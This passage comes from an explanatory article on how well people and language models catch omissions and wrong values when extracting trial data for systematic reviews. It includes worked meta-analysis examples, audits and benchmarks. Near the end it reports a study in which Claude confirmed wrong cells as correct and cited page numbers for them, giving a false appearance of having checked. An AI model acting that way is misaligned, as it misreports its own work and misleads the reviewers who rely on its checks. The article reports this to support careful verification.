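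The same study also shows how a checker can be unable to repair an omission. Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that a value the pipeline misses is "invisible to the annotator", and they propose letting annotators add missed values directly in a future version. Even with this limitation, the draft improved overall accuracy, presumably because the model missed fewer of the scattered facts than the clinicians did.

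MedGemma alone averaged 69.3% accuracy, and the clinicians who corrected its output reached 89%, but we cannot subtract one figure from the other to see what the checking achieved, because they cover different sets of variables. The 69.3% is an average over 12 variables, three of which scored zero because the model extracted no value for them. On the other nine, the model averaged 92%. For the clinicians' 89%, Neuse and colleagues excluded variables with missing reference data or fewer than four mentions.

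That exclusion matters for rare items. A serious adverse event that affected two patients would have fallen below the four-mention threshold, and omissions of such events are among those that reviewers most need to catch.

Searching hundreds of notes is also harder than reading one article, so a machine's draft probably helps less in a systematic review. The closest comparison in a review setting, in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, had only two participants, who each extracted five studies by hand and corrected an AI draft for another five.

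### Counts before and after checking

To separate the two scenarios, researchers would need to save the machine's output before the checker opens it. Adjudicators would then score the saved and corrected versions against the same reference, counting missing and wrong items separately to get the detection rate for each type of error. Neither the abstract by Gartlehner and colleagues nor Gartlehner's slides report Claude's errors before checking.

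Some teams that use models in their own reviews do report what their checks changed. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, Nielsen, Bricca and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5, through Microsoft's Copilot, to extract data from 76 publications about children with asthma, diabetes or arthritis. The researcher who supervised the extraction checked the output, and then a second researcher checked it again. They amended the data for 43 publications (57%).

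The 57% is the share of publications with at least one changed cell, not the share of entries that were wrong. Nielsen and colleagues call the amendments minor. Most made descriptions consistent across studies or added figures, such as participants' ages, that the researchers had calculated from what the authors reported.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a study of research on software flaws, shows how much error rates can differ when counted by field and by record. The researchers had a language model draft a structured record of each paper and then checked the drafts. They found 19 wrong values in 372 field checks (5.1%). Each was in a different record, so 19 of the 31 records (61%) needed a correction. The 57% that Nielsen and colleagues report is therefore compatible with a field error rate of a few percent.

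The researchers could check most values against a quoted passage from the paper, but they had to search the paper itself to check entries of "not reported".

Checkers restore some missing items. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a description of a system that screens and extracts studies with several AI agents, mentions source checks that put back missing participant counts in one review and removed labels that the papers did not support in another. None of these three works reports how many missing and wrong items the checkers failed to find, which is the other number needed for the formula.

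Two trials in progress may help. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for one of them, a randomized comparison of the two methods. It would be a harder test for the machine than the one in the six reviews, where the human-only arm used a single extractor and a verifier.

The other protocol scores wrong values as false negatives. The researchers plan to extract 70 items from each of 100 trials in children, using either Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human verifier or two people. They will upload the supplementary files along with the articles, which removes one common cause of omissions. They posted the protocol in June 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

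The researchers will also keep Claude's output from before the human check, which the six reviews lacked. According to the protocol, though, they will examine that output only for items on which the two finished versions disagree. Suppose Claude leaves out a quality-of-life score, the verifier adds it, and the human-only team has it too. The finished versions would agree, so the analysis would not count the verifier's correction. The researchers would need to score all of Claude's output to count the omissions the verifier caught.

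When one item depends on another, the researchers will count only the first error. For example, if the extractor identifies the wrong primary outcome, the wrong result for that outcome will not count as a second error. This keeps one mistake from inflating the total, but it also means that leaving out an entire outcome may count the same as mistyping one number.

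## How a missing outcome or adverse event changes a review's result

People leave items out of an extraction whether or not a machine helps them. The effect on the review's conclusion depends on which results are missing, as a small invented meta-analysis can show.

### The same five trials with two different mistakes

Suppose a review covers five trials of a drug for preventing heart attacks. Each trial's result is a risk ratio, the risk of a heart attack on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, so a value below 1 favours the drug. Analysts pool the natural logarithms of these ratios because, on that scale, halving and doubling the risk are equally far from zero. The five log risk ratios are −0.40, −0.35, −0.30, −0.05 and 0.00, each with a standard error of 0.15. The last two trials found little or no effect.

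The simplest method is a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that all the trials estimate the same effect. As Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain, it weights each trial by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Here every trial has the same weight (1 / 0.15² = 44.4), so the pooled result is a plain average:

Pooled log risk ratio = (−0.40 − 0.35 − 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.00) / 5 = −0.22

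Standard error = 1 / √(5 × 44.4) = 0.067

95% confidence interval = −0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.067 = −0.351 to −0.089

Converting these back from logarithms gives a risk ratio of 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92).

Now suppose that nobody extracts the last two trials' results:

Pooled log risk ratio = (−0.40 − 0.35 − 0.30) / 3 = −0.35

Standard error = 1 / √(3 × 44.4) = 0.087

The risk ratio becomes 0.70 (0.59 to 0.84). If someone instead extracts all five results but types the first as −0.04, the sum is −0.74, the average is −0.148 and the risk ratio is 0.86 (0.76 to 0.98).

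If 20 in every 100 people on placebo have a heart attack, the correct analysis implies that the drug prevents about four of them. The analysis without the two null results implies six, and the one with the typing error implies three.

### What a reader can see on the forest plot

Reviews usually present a meta-analysis as a forest plot. Each trial has its own row, with a block at its estimate and a horizontal line for its confidence interval. A diamond at the bottom marks the pooled result.

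This plot labels the mistyped trial by name and shows its risk ratio as 0.96, so anyone who opens the trial's paper can find the correct value, 0.67. The mistake is still easy to miss, because 0.96 looks like an ordinary null result and is close to the two real ones. If the slip had produced a log risk ratio of −4.0, the plotted risk ratio would have been 0.02 and the row would have stood out.

With the two null trials missing, the plot has three rows, all correct, and looks more consistent than the true plot. Reviewers often report I², the percentage of the variation between results that is due to real differences between trials rather than chance. It is 32% for all five trials and 0% for the remaining three. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to check the data again when trials disagree strongly, because an extraction error may be the cause. Reviewers who follow this advice would catch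 the −4.0, but leaving out the null results removes the disagreement that would have prompted a check.

Repeating the calculation would not help either. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, tried to reproduce the first meta-analysis in each of 121 reviews. They succeeded for 104, and none of the reproduced results differed in a way that would change the interpretation. They used the reviews' own data without comparing them with the original trials, so the three-trial analysis above would have passed their check.

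A careful reader could still compare the plot with the review's list of included trials and ask why two are missing. But if the extraction form has "not reported" for both, the review's explanation for their absence will be false.

### Random and one-sided omissions

Two of the five trials can be omitted in ten ways, and the pooled risk ratio ranges from 0.70 to 0.89 depending on which two are missing. The average of the ten log risk ratios is −0.22, the same as for the full set, so random omissions do not bias the estimate. But the standard error rises by 29%, and in three of the ten cases the confidence interval includes 1, so reviewers could no longer rule out that the drug has no effect. Random omissions can therefore change the conclusion of an individual review, but their effects tend to cancel out across many reviews.

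The errors no longer cancel if null results are more likely to be missing, and there is some evidence that they are in models' extractions. A meta-analysis is biased when the available evidence differs systematically from the missing evidence, as Page, Sterne and colleagues state in *ROB-ME*, a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence.

More trials would not remove the bias. With 50 trials in the same proportions and all 20 null results missing, the pooled risk ratio would still be 0.70, but its confidence interval would narrow to between 0.67 and 0.74. The correct value of 0.80 would now lie well outside it. A large review with one-sided omissions can be more misleading than a small one because its wrong estimate looks more precise.

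### Audits of published reviews

To find out how often such mistakes change real reviews, researchers have gone back to the original trials and extracted the data again. Nearly all of this work concerns reviews in which people extracted the data by hand.

Four of the six studies that Mathes and colleagues found measured how often reviews contain errors. One of them, Jones and colleagues (2005), is the best-known evidence against alarm about extraction errors. A statistician checked the data in reviews from one Cochrane group and found errors in about half of them, including misreadings such as taking a standard error for a standard deviation. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the count as 20 of 34 reviews, or 59%. Every error changed a summary result, but according to Jones and colleagues none changed a review's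 conclusions.

Another of the four, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler, 2013), compared three reviews of the same eight hip-surgery trials. Carroll et al. took their own review as the standard and found inaccurate data in 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the outcome and the review. Reviewers had selected different results more often, in 8% to 42% of cases. The pooled risk ratios nevertheless differed by no more than 0.05.

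Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) found that errors had larger effects. They drew two trials at random from each of 27 meta-analyses that used standardized mean differences, which express a treatment's effect in standard deviations. In 17 of the 27 (63%), the effect for at least one of the two trials was off by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They then fully repeated ten of the meta-analyses that had errors, and in seven the pooled effect was also off by more than 0.1.

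Xu and colleagues carried out by far the largest audit, covering 201 reviews of adverse events published between 2015 and 2020, with 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 trials. They compared the reviews' numbers with the trials' papers, supplements and registry entries, and with drug companies' websites. They could not reproduce the data for 1,762 trials (17%). At least one such trial appeared in 554 of the meta-analyses (67%) and in 171 of the reviews (85%). In total, 83% of the reviews reported that two people had extracted the data.

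Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into five types:

| Type of error | What happened | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The number was wrong, for example because it belonged to another outcome | 867 | 49.2% |
| Ambiguous | No available source contained the number, and the review did not explain it | 526 | 29.9% |
| Zero assumption | The trial did not report the outcome, and the reviewers entered zero events | 221 | 12.5% |
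| Misidentification | The reviewers left out an eligible result, or included an ineligible or duplicate one | 115 | 6.5% |
| Mismatching | The numbers were right but in the wrong treatment group | 33 | 1.9% |

They then corrected and repeated the 288 meta-analyses that had only unambiguous errors. The pooled effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of these (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). The direction of the effect reversed in 10 (3.5%), and statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6%). In one case, an odds ratio of 3.82, which suggested serious harm, became 0.93 after correction.

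These percentages cover only meta-analyses known to contain errors. Including the 275 that had none lowers the share whose significance changed to 19 of 563, or 3.4%. Neither figure includes the 266 meta-analyses with ambiguous errors, because nobody could establish the right numbers for them.

*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a smaller and more recent audit, also found limited consequences. Two researchers repeated the screening, extraction and calculations for ten reviews without seeing the original results. After they corrected their own mistakes, five of the ten meta-analyses still differed from the originals by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its interval, but none differed in direction or significance.

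So most extraction errors seem to leave conclusions unchanged. This is reassuring about wrong values but less so about missing ones, because the audits essentially checked extracted values against the papers. Gøtzsche and colleagues drew their trials from those already in each meta-analysis, and Xu and colleagues began with the trials whose numbers the reviews had printed. Xu and colleagues did record some eligible results that reviews had left out, such as a cancer trial that reported diarrhoea but was missing from the diarrhoea meta-analysis. They grouped these omissions with two other mistakes as misidentification, so omissions account for at most 6.5% of the errors found, though the true share is probably higher.

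An audit that looked for missing trials found more serious effects. Ford and colleagues (2010) repeated the study selection, extraction and calculations for 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Hamilton and colleagues report that the original reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials, wrongly included 35 and made 80 extraction errors. Correcting all of these mistakes reversed the statistical significance of four of the 16 results. The reversals can't be attributed to the missing trials alone, because Ford and colleagues corrected all three kinds of mistake together. The original reviewers also missed whole trials, whereas a careless extractor misses results. But a trial is left out of a meta-analysis whether nobody found it or nobody extracted its result.

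### Adverse events

Serious adverse events are rare, so a meta-analysis of them may depend on a handful of cases. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people in each group, with two deaths in the treatment group and one in the control group. Recording one treatment death instead of two changes the risk ratio from 2 to 1, and the apparent harm disappears.

Omissions can do the same. Suppose four trials of a drug each have 500 people on the drug and 500 on placebo, and the reviewers want to know whether the drug causes serious liver injury:

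| Trial | Cases on the drug | Cases on placebo | Where the paper reports them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Results section |
| B | 1 | 0 | Results section |
| C | 7 | 1 | Table in the supplement |
| D | Unknown | Unknown | Nowhere |

Deeks and colleagues recommend the Peto method for events this rare, provided that the groups are of similar size and the effect is not extremely large. It compares the number of cases on the drug with the number expected if the drug made no difference. In trials A, B and C there were 11 cases, so we would expect 5.5 on the drug, but there were nine. The method divides the excess (3.5) by its variance (2.74, or about a quarter of the number of cases) to get the logarithm of the odds ratio:

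Log odds ratio = 3.5 / 2.74 = 1.28

Odds ratio = 3.6 (1.1 to 11.8)

For rare events, an odds ratio is almost identical to a risk ratio, so the drug appears to more than triple the risk. The next table shows how different mistakes change this result. The last column gives the extra cases per 1,000 people treated, calculated from the difference in risk between the groups.

| How the reviewers handle the trials | Odds ratio | Extra cases per 1,000 |
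|---|---|---|
| Use A, B and C, and leave out D | 3.6 (1.1 to 11.8) | 4.7 |
| Use A, B and C, and enter zero cases for D | 3.6 (1.1 to 11.8) | 3.5 |
| Miss the table for C, and leave out C and D | 1.9 (0.2 to 18.7) | 1.0 |
| Miss the table for C, enter zero cases for C, and leave out D | 1.9 (0.2 to 18.7) | 0.7 |

Missing one supplementary table turns fairly clear evidence of harm into an inconclusive result.

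Entering zeros for trial D is the zero-assumption error, and whether it changes the result depends on the method of analysis. Deeks and colleagues explain that analyses of odds ratios and risk ratios normally drop trials with no events in either group, because such trials provide no information about the ratio. The odds ratio therefore stays at 3.6. Analyses of risk differences keep these trials, so the invented zeros reduce the estimated harm from 4.7 extra cases per 1,000 to 3.5. Xu and colleagues likewise expect the error to bias results towards no effect when the groups are of similar size.

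Even when the zeros don't change the ratio, they can mislead readers. The review would seem to have liver injury data from 4,000 people when it has data from only 3,000.

The last row combines an omission with a false zero, for example when a model enters "not reported" for trial C and an analyst reads this as "none". The risk difference is slightly smaller than if the reviewers had left the trial out, and the analysis counts 1,000 people as free of a condition that eight of them had.

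Omissions can therefore favour the drug on benefits without favouring it on harms. Leaving out null results makes a benefit look larger, and leaving out a table of adverse events can hide a harm, so a review with both gaps would present the drug as more effective and safer than the trials found. But if extractors skip only the adverse events that were equally common in both groups, the remaining ones will make the drug look more dangerous.

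### Results nobody published and results nobody extracted

Trial D's liver data are missing because the researchers never published them, while trial C's were published in a table that the extraction missed. The two gaps look the same in the finished meta-analysis but need different remedies.

Researchers have long known that unpublished results bias reviews. Page and colleagues distinguish unpublished studies from results left out of published ones. In their example, investigators test an injection for shoulder pain and find that it improves strength but not pain or function. They might never submit the paper, or they might publish the strength result and either leave out the other two or say only that pain and function were "not different between groups".

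To find a result that was never published, reviewers have to search trial registries and documents submitted to regulators, or write to the investigators. If the result was published but not extracted, they only need to return to the paper and its supplement. Reviewers who mistake an unpublished result for an unextracted one waste time rereading the paper, and those who make the opposite mistake give up on the paper too early.

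Results that a paper reports incompletely fall in between, and an extractor can easily mistake them for unpublished ones. Suppose the paper for the fourth heart-attack trial gives a risk ratio of 0.95 and "*p* = 0.74", with no confidence interval. A form with a field for the interval might come back marked "not reported", and the trial would drop out of the analysis. But a *p*-value of 0.74 corresponds to an estimate 0.33 standard errors from zero, so the missing standard error can be worked out:

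Standard error = |ln 0.95| / 0.33 = 0.05 / 0.33 = 0.15

Reviewers can then include the trial in the meta-analysis. They could not do this if the paper gave only the *p*-value, without the risk ratio.

Real reviews also leave out usable results. *Intermittent Catheterization* re-examined a 2014 Cochrane review of 31 bladder catheter trials. The review treated eight of the trials as having no data in a usable form, but two of them did. The re-examination also found eligible data that the reviewers had never extracted, and the review's figures for six of the eight trials in one analysis did not match the original papers.

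Hamilton and colleagues found an eligible trial that had reported medians and ranges instead of the means and standard deviations that the meta-analysis needed. When they estimated the means and standard deviations and added the trial, the pooled effect changed direction. The new result is not necessarily right, because the pooled effect may have been close to zero to begin with and the conversion relies on assumptions about how the data were distributed. But leaving the trial out had also determined the direction of the effect, without anyone intending it to.

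Page and colleagues recommend that reviewers make a table with a row for each study and a column for each meta-analysis, record whether each result is available, and then consider why any are missing. In their examples, the investigators may not have measured the outcome, may not have analysed it, or may not have reported the result because they disliked it. If a model overlooks a result in a study's supplement and a checker accepts "not reported", the reviewers could wrongly suspect the investigators of hiding it.

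## Whether a second model can find what the first one left out

When a model and a checker both miss a table in a supplement, another reading of the study might still find it. Few teams have time for one, so a common proposal is to use a second language model, which receives the study and the finished form and reports anything wrong or missing. A model doesn't tire, and it costs little to run. But it can help with omissions only if it can detect what is absent, which models have had difficulty doing even in very simple tasks.

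### Finding deletions with both texts in view

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and sets of changes to computer code. The 4,302 tests averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a short program could have solved all of them perfectly.

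The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, and GPT-4o had 42%. The two best models scored above 95% on the number sequences, but no model scored above 40% on the code.

To find out whether deletions were the problem, the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. On deletions, the same models scored about 57 percentage points lower on average. Models would probably be worse at spotting a wrong value on an extraction form than at finding these inserted lines. A line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without the original to compare, but the misplaced 7.9 on the migraine form looks like the numbers around it.

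Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which most current language models use their input. For each word, the model weights the other positions in the text by relevance and draws information from those with the most weight. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no position in the copy to receive weight. To detect the deletion, the model has to start from the line in the original and establish that nothing in the copy matches it.

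To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model how many lines are missing and where, which would help whatever the cause. Either way, visible blanks on a data extraction form should help a model find missing items, because they work like these markers.

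### Reviewing a list that may be incomplete

All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave a similar task to GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. The model received 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit the rule. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words deleted. The model had to name any words to remove or add, so it could find a deleted word just by checking the 15 words against the rule.

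GPT-5.1 caught the added words 94% of the time and the deleted words 64% of the time. But it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms gives a better idea of what it could detect:

Added words: 94.3 − 64.0 = 30.3 percentage points

Deleted words: 63.6 − 54.4 = 9.2 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for deleted words runs from −1.3 to 19.7, so the model may have restored words no more often than its general tendency to suggest additions would predict. Subtracting false alarms may penalize the model too much for both kinds of error, because it had to name a particular word to score a catch, while any suggestion on a correct list seems to have counted as a false alarm.

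Smaller models had the same difficulty with a harder version of the task that used lists of synonyms. Qwen2.5-72B restored 37.5% of the missing synonyms, far more than the smaller models in its family, but it also suggested an average of 5.5 unsupported additions per complete list. A review team would have to check each suggestion against the paper.

Chen and colleagues also argue that even a reviewer who can judge perfectly whether any given item belongs on a list can find a missing item only by thinking of it first, which means redoing part of the original task. This argument doesn't depend on how models work.

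The argument shows that the reviewer can't confirm that a list is complete, but the reviewer may still notice a particular omission. It also assumes that the reviewer has no independent list of what should be there, but in a systematic review the protocol supplies part of one.

### Judging a whole document against its source

Fox and colleagues ran the test most like checking an extraction, because the model had to compare a document with the longer source it came from. They build commercial AI evaluation tools and designed the method they recommend, but they released their data and prompts.

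They made 500 pairs of clinical notes from transcripts of acted or invented consultations. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a deleted fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A language model then read the transcript and a note and judged the note. The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it judged once or eight times.

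Fox and colleagues measured the designs by paired discrimination, which is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half. A judge that can't tell the notes apart gets 0.5. One design gave the note with the missing fact a lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%:

Paired discrimination = 0.27 + 0.63 / 2 = 0.585

In the remaining 10% of pairs, it gave the incomplete note the *higher* score.

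Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. These figures overstate how well the judges would do in real use, where there is no clean version of the note for comparison. On single notes, the two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

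Rewording the instructions did little, and neither did software that automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the highest-scoring versions. Letting the judge reason at length before answering raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in one design, but it also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap between the two remained.

The main tests used one family of GPT models. When the researchers repeated two designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the better design scored 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on additions and alterations. That design flagged 20% of notes with omissions and only 2% of clean notes, so stronger models may improve on the main results without a change in method.

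### Listing the facts first

The method that worked better replaces the question "is anything missing?" with many questions that have something definite to look for. Fox and colleagues built it as a pipeline:

1. A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note. It listed about 39 per note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
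3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. A model takes a second look at every fact that the judge called absent.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

In the main evaluation, the second model flagged 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and three of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It flagged 39.7% of the notes that lacked a critical fact.

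The last step matters because averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, which the researchers tried first, barely separated the two kinds of notes. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with omissions 0.929, since one missing fact among 38 changes an average very little. On a smaller set of notes held back for testing, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% with the same share of false alarms. A model's overall completeness score for an extraction form would have the same problem, because one lost outcome among 40 fields would hardly change the score.

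Giving a judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79, so most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts.

The automatic prompt search also produced a prompt that tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. This worked only when the model had room to reason. In a majority vote over three runs, the model flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones.

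| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 |
| Pipeline | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt found more omissions than the pipeline and cost a tenth as much. But the pipeline identifies the missing fact, while the prompt gives only a score, so someone would have to reread the whole source to find out what was missing.

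With either method, a flag is worth following up, but a team learns very little from the absence of one. Suppose that 30 of 100 documents have an omission and that the rates in the table apply. The pipeline would flag seven of the 30 and two of the other 70. Of the about 91 unflagged documents, 23 would still have an omission, or 25%, compared with 30% before the check.

### What the method still misses

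Both methods miss almost all omissions when the note repeats the deleted fact somewhere else. An examination finding might disappear from the examination section, for example, while the diagnosis still mentions it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions lose the least information, but in 90% of such pairs the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a reader might not look for it.

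The pipeline is also poor at catching false statements, as the table shows, because an invented fact doesn't reduce the number of true facts in the note. A team that used it would need a separate check for wrong values.

The false-alarm rates did not carry over to real notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial software, of which 87 had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 but also 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had confirmed no fault. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the audit had not counted. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32% with a 5% false-alarm rate.

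The test may also be circular, because the researchers planted the omissions using fact lists that a model had drawn from the transcripts, and the pipeline looks for omissions by making the same kind of list. They answer that a cruder method with different prompts did about as well on paired discrimination, and that a physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician was one of the paper's authors, though he did not know which judgment came from which judge.

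### How extraction forms differ from clinical notes

An extraction form should be easier to check than a clinical note in some ways. A good note leaves out much of what the patient said, so the judge has to decide whether each missing fact matters. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag missing facts of only supporting importance, it flagged 36% of the clean notes. A review protocol specifies in advance much of what an extraction form should include. Each result also normally has one place on the form, so a deleted value is less likely to still appear elsewhere.

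A related problem can still occur when a trial uses two questionnaires for the same outcome and the form contains only one of them. Each question to the model therefore has to name the questionnaire, the time point and the group.

Listing the facts is probably harder for a published trial than for a consultation. In a separate check on 27 consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the listing model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. Trials are longer, with results spread over tables, figures and supplements. Listing those results is the same task as extracting them, so the second model can fail in the same way as the first. If it also leaves out the quality-of-life score, no later step will check for it.

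Reasoning may help a model list a trial's results. Chen and colleagues found that when GPT-5.1 could reason first, the F1 score of its lists of words that fit a rule rose from 0.67 to 0.98. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96. When the models wrote tests for computer programs from prose descriptions, where no simple rule determines what to include, reasoning helped Claude a lot and GPT-5.1 not at all. Listing a trial's results probably falls between these two tasks, because the protocol states what to look for but applying it takes judgement.

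### Models checking real extractions

Few studies have tested a model that checks someone else's extraction of study data, and the clearest one did not deliberately leave items out for the model to find. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024 to check data that a person had extracted from ten documents about health and urban planning. They gave it the review protocol, the extraction form and the documents in batches of five.

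The researchers first had a second model check the real extraction. The model proposed 38 additional passages, and the person who had done the extraction thought eight might add something. Most of the others were already on the form, and four came from the wrong place, such as another document. This is weak evidence that a model can restore missing material, because the person judging its suggestions was assessing criticism of their own work.

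The researchers then planted errors in the form by changing publication dates, entering the wrong type of policy, swapping columns and rows, and inserting unrelated sentences. The model caught two of the 39 errors, a wrong date and an unrelated sentence. It also confirmed many wrong cells as correct and cited page numbers for them, which could easily persuade a human checker that the model had checked them.

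This model failed on wrong values, the kind of error that the other tests suggest models detect best. The setup probably explains much of the failure. The researchers deliberately used a simple approach, with one prompt covering many fields in several documents, and much of the data was open-ended text. Developers have since replaced this model several times, and a current one would very likely catch more. The result still shows that when a model fluently confirms extracted data, that is poor evidence that it checked them.

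Asking a model to check its own extraction does not seem to help much either, judging by the tests by Li and colleagues.

### When two models agree

Another approach imitates dual independent extraction, using two models instead of two people. When their answers differ, each model receives the other's answer, rechecks the source, and keeps or changes its own answer.

Having two models extract the same data and criticize each other's answers where they disagree is a sensible way to find wrong values, since two models are unlikely to invent the same wrong number. It also finds omissions that only one model made. But if both models write "not reported" for a value the paper does report, there is no disagreement to criticize, and the match looks like confirmation.

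How often this happens depends on how closely the models' failures coincide. The study of knee surgery described earlier, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, allows a rough estimate. Of its 384 fields, GPT-5.2 failed to get 56 fully right, and Gemini 3 Pro 58. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same field about nine times:

Expected joint failures = 56 × 58 / 384 = 8.5

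According to the paper's breakdown, both models failed on 45 fields, so Gemini was fully right on only 11 (20%) of the 56 fields that GPT-5.2 had not got fully right. The paper's summary gives a higher count of fields that at least one model got right, which would reduce the joint failures to 19, still more than twice the expected number. Some joint failures would show up as disagreements between the models, because they may have gone wrong in different ways, and in others the human reference may have been wrong. But fields that are hard for one model clearly tend to be hard for the other.

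Less similar tools may share fewer errors. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit made errors in 10 of 90 answers and GPT-4o in 14. If those errors were independent, the tools would be expected to share one or two (10 × 14 / 90 = 1.6). They shared only one, perhaps because they struggled with different parts of the papers.

Even very different models will miss the same item if it is not in the files they receive, as with the adverse-event table in the migraine trial's supplement.

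## Procedures for finding what is missing

To find omissions, the second reader, whether a model or a person, needs a list of what the study should contain, and someone has to draw it up without looking at the form. A review team can build its checking around such a list. Researchers have tested parts of the procedure below on data extraction, while other parts come from auditing and ecology or are only recommendations.

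### Listing what should be there

Before opening the machine's output, the checker lists the items the form should contain, using the review protocol, the trial's registration, the paper's methods section, and the titles of all the paper's tables, figures and supplementary files.

For the migraine trial, the protocol lists four outcomes at week 12, the chronic-migraine subgroup and adverse events. The team writes this part once because it is the same for every trial. Investigators file the registration in a public registry, ideally before they recruit anyone, and it lists the outcomes they planned to measure and when. The methods section names the questionnaires, which matters if the trial used two for quality of life. Table titles show where the results are. A title such as "Adverse events by treatment group" takes a second to read and points to the ten numbers that the model missed.

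Comparing these sources also helps to distinguish an unpublished result from a published one that was not extracted. If the registration and the methods section both mention a quality-of-life score but the paper and its supplement give no result, the investigators have not published one. The same list can supply the rows and columns that Page and colleagues want in a review's table of missing results.

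Checkers should write the list before reading the form, because the form can change their view of what belongs on the list, as the software's marks may have done for the mammogram readers. A written list may not prevent this, but a checker who wants to drop an item at least has to cross it out.

Most of the evidence for listing a source's facts before judging the copy comes from models, which found more omissions when they did this. Nobody seems to have tested it on people who check extractions. The closest evidence from people is that the ten scientists who judged answers about their own papers noticed more faulty citations once they had a checklist that covered them.

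### Requiring an answer for every item

The team then turns the list into fixed fields and instructs the model to fill each one with a value or "not reported" and to say where the evidence is. An extra field for "other results found" gives the model a place to record an unexpected harm.

Naming the items is the best-tested part of the procedure. In tests by Li and colleagues, recall rose by almost 15 percentage points when the prompt named the outcomes. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes an extraction system with a person in the loop, likewise treats the field specification as the biggest influence on quality, based on 125 studies from four completed reviews. The system's developers refined their specifications on pilot papers from the same four reviews, so they did not measure how well a specification works in a new review without a pilot.

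A good specification names the item and the details to extract. For female participants, for example, Gartlehner suggests asking for the count and the percentage, to one decimal place, in each treatment group.

*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of 51 recommendations on using generative AI in software engineering reviews, advises researchers to prompt the tool for a quotation or page reference for each value. These references make checking easier to document but may not make checking more accurate. In the trial of software that linked values to their sources, verifiers with the links made no fewer errors than verifiers without them.

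Some correct values are calculated from other numbers in a paper, so they have no single location. When Gartlehner tested Claude, it returned 17 women (40.5%) for the placebo group of a trial whose paper gave only the total and the percentage of men. According to its response to a follow-up question, it had subtracted the men. A checker who searched the paper for "17 (40.5%)" would find nothing and might delete the value, so the location field for a calculated number should list its inputs.

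A "not reported" entry has no passage to quote, so the most useful thing the model can give is a list of the places where the item would normally appear. If the list for adverse events includes the results section and two tables but no supplementary file, the checker can start with the supplementary file. The list does not prove that the model searched those places, since Claude cited page numbers for cells with wrong values in the test by Stewart-Evans and colleagues.

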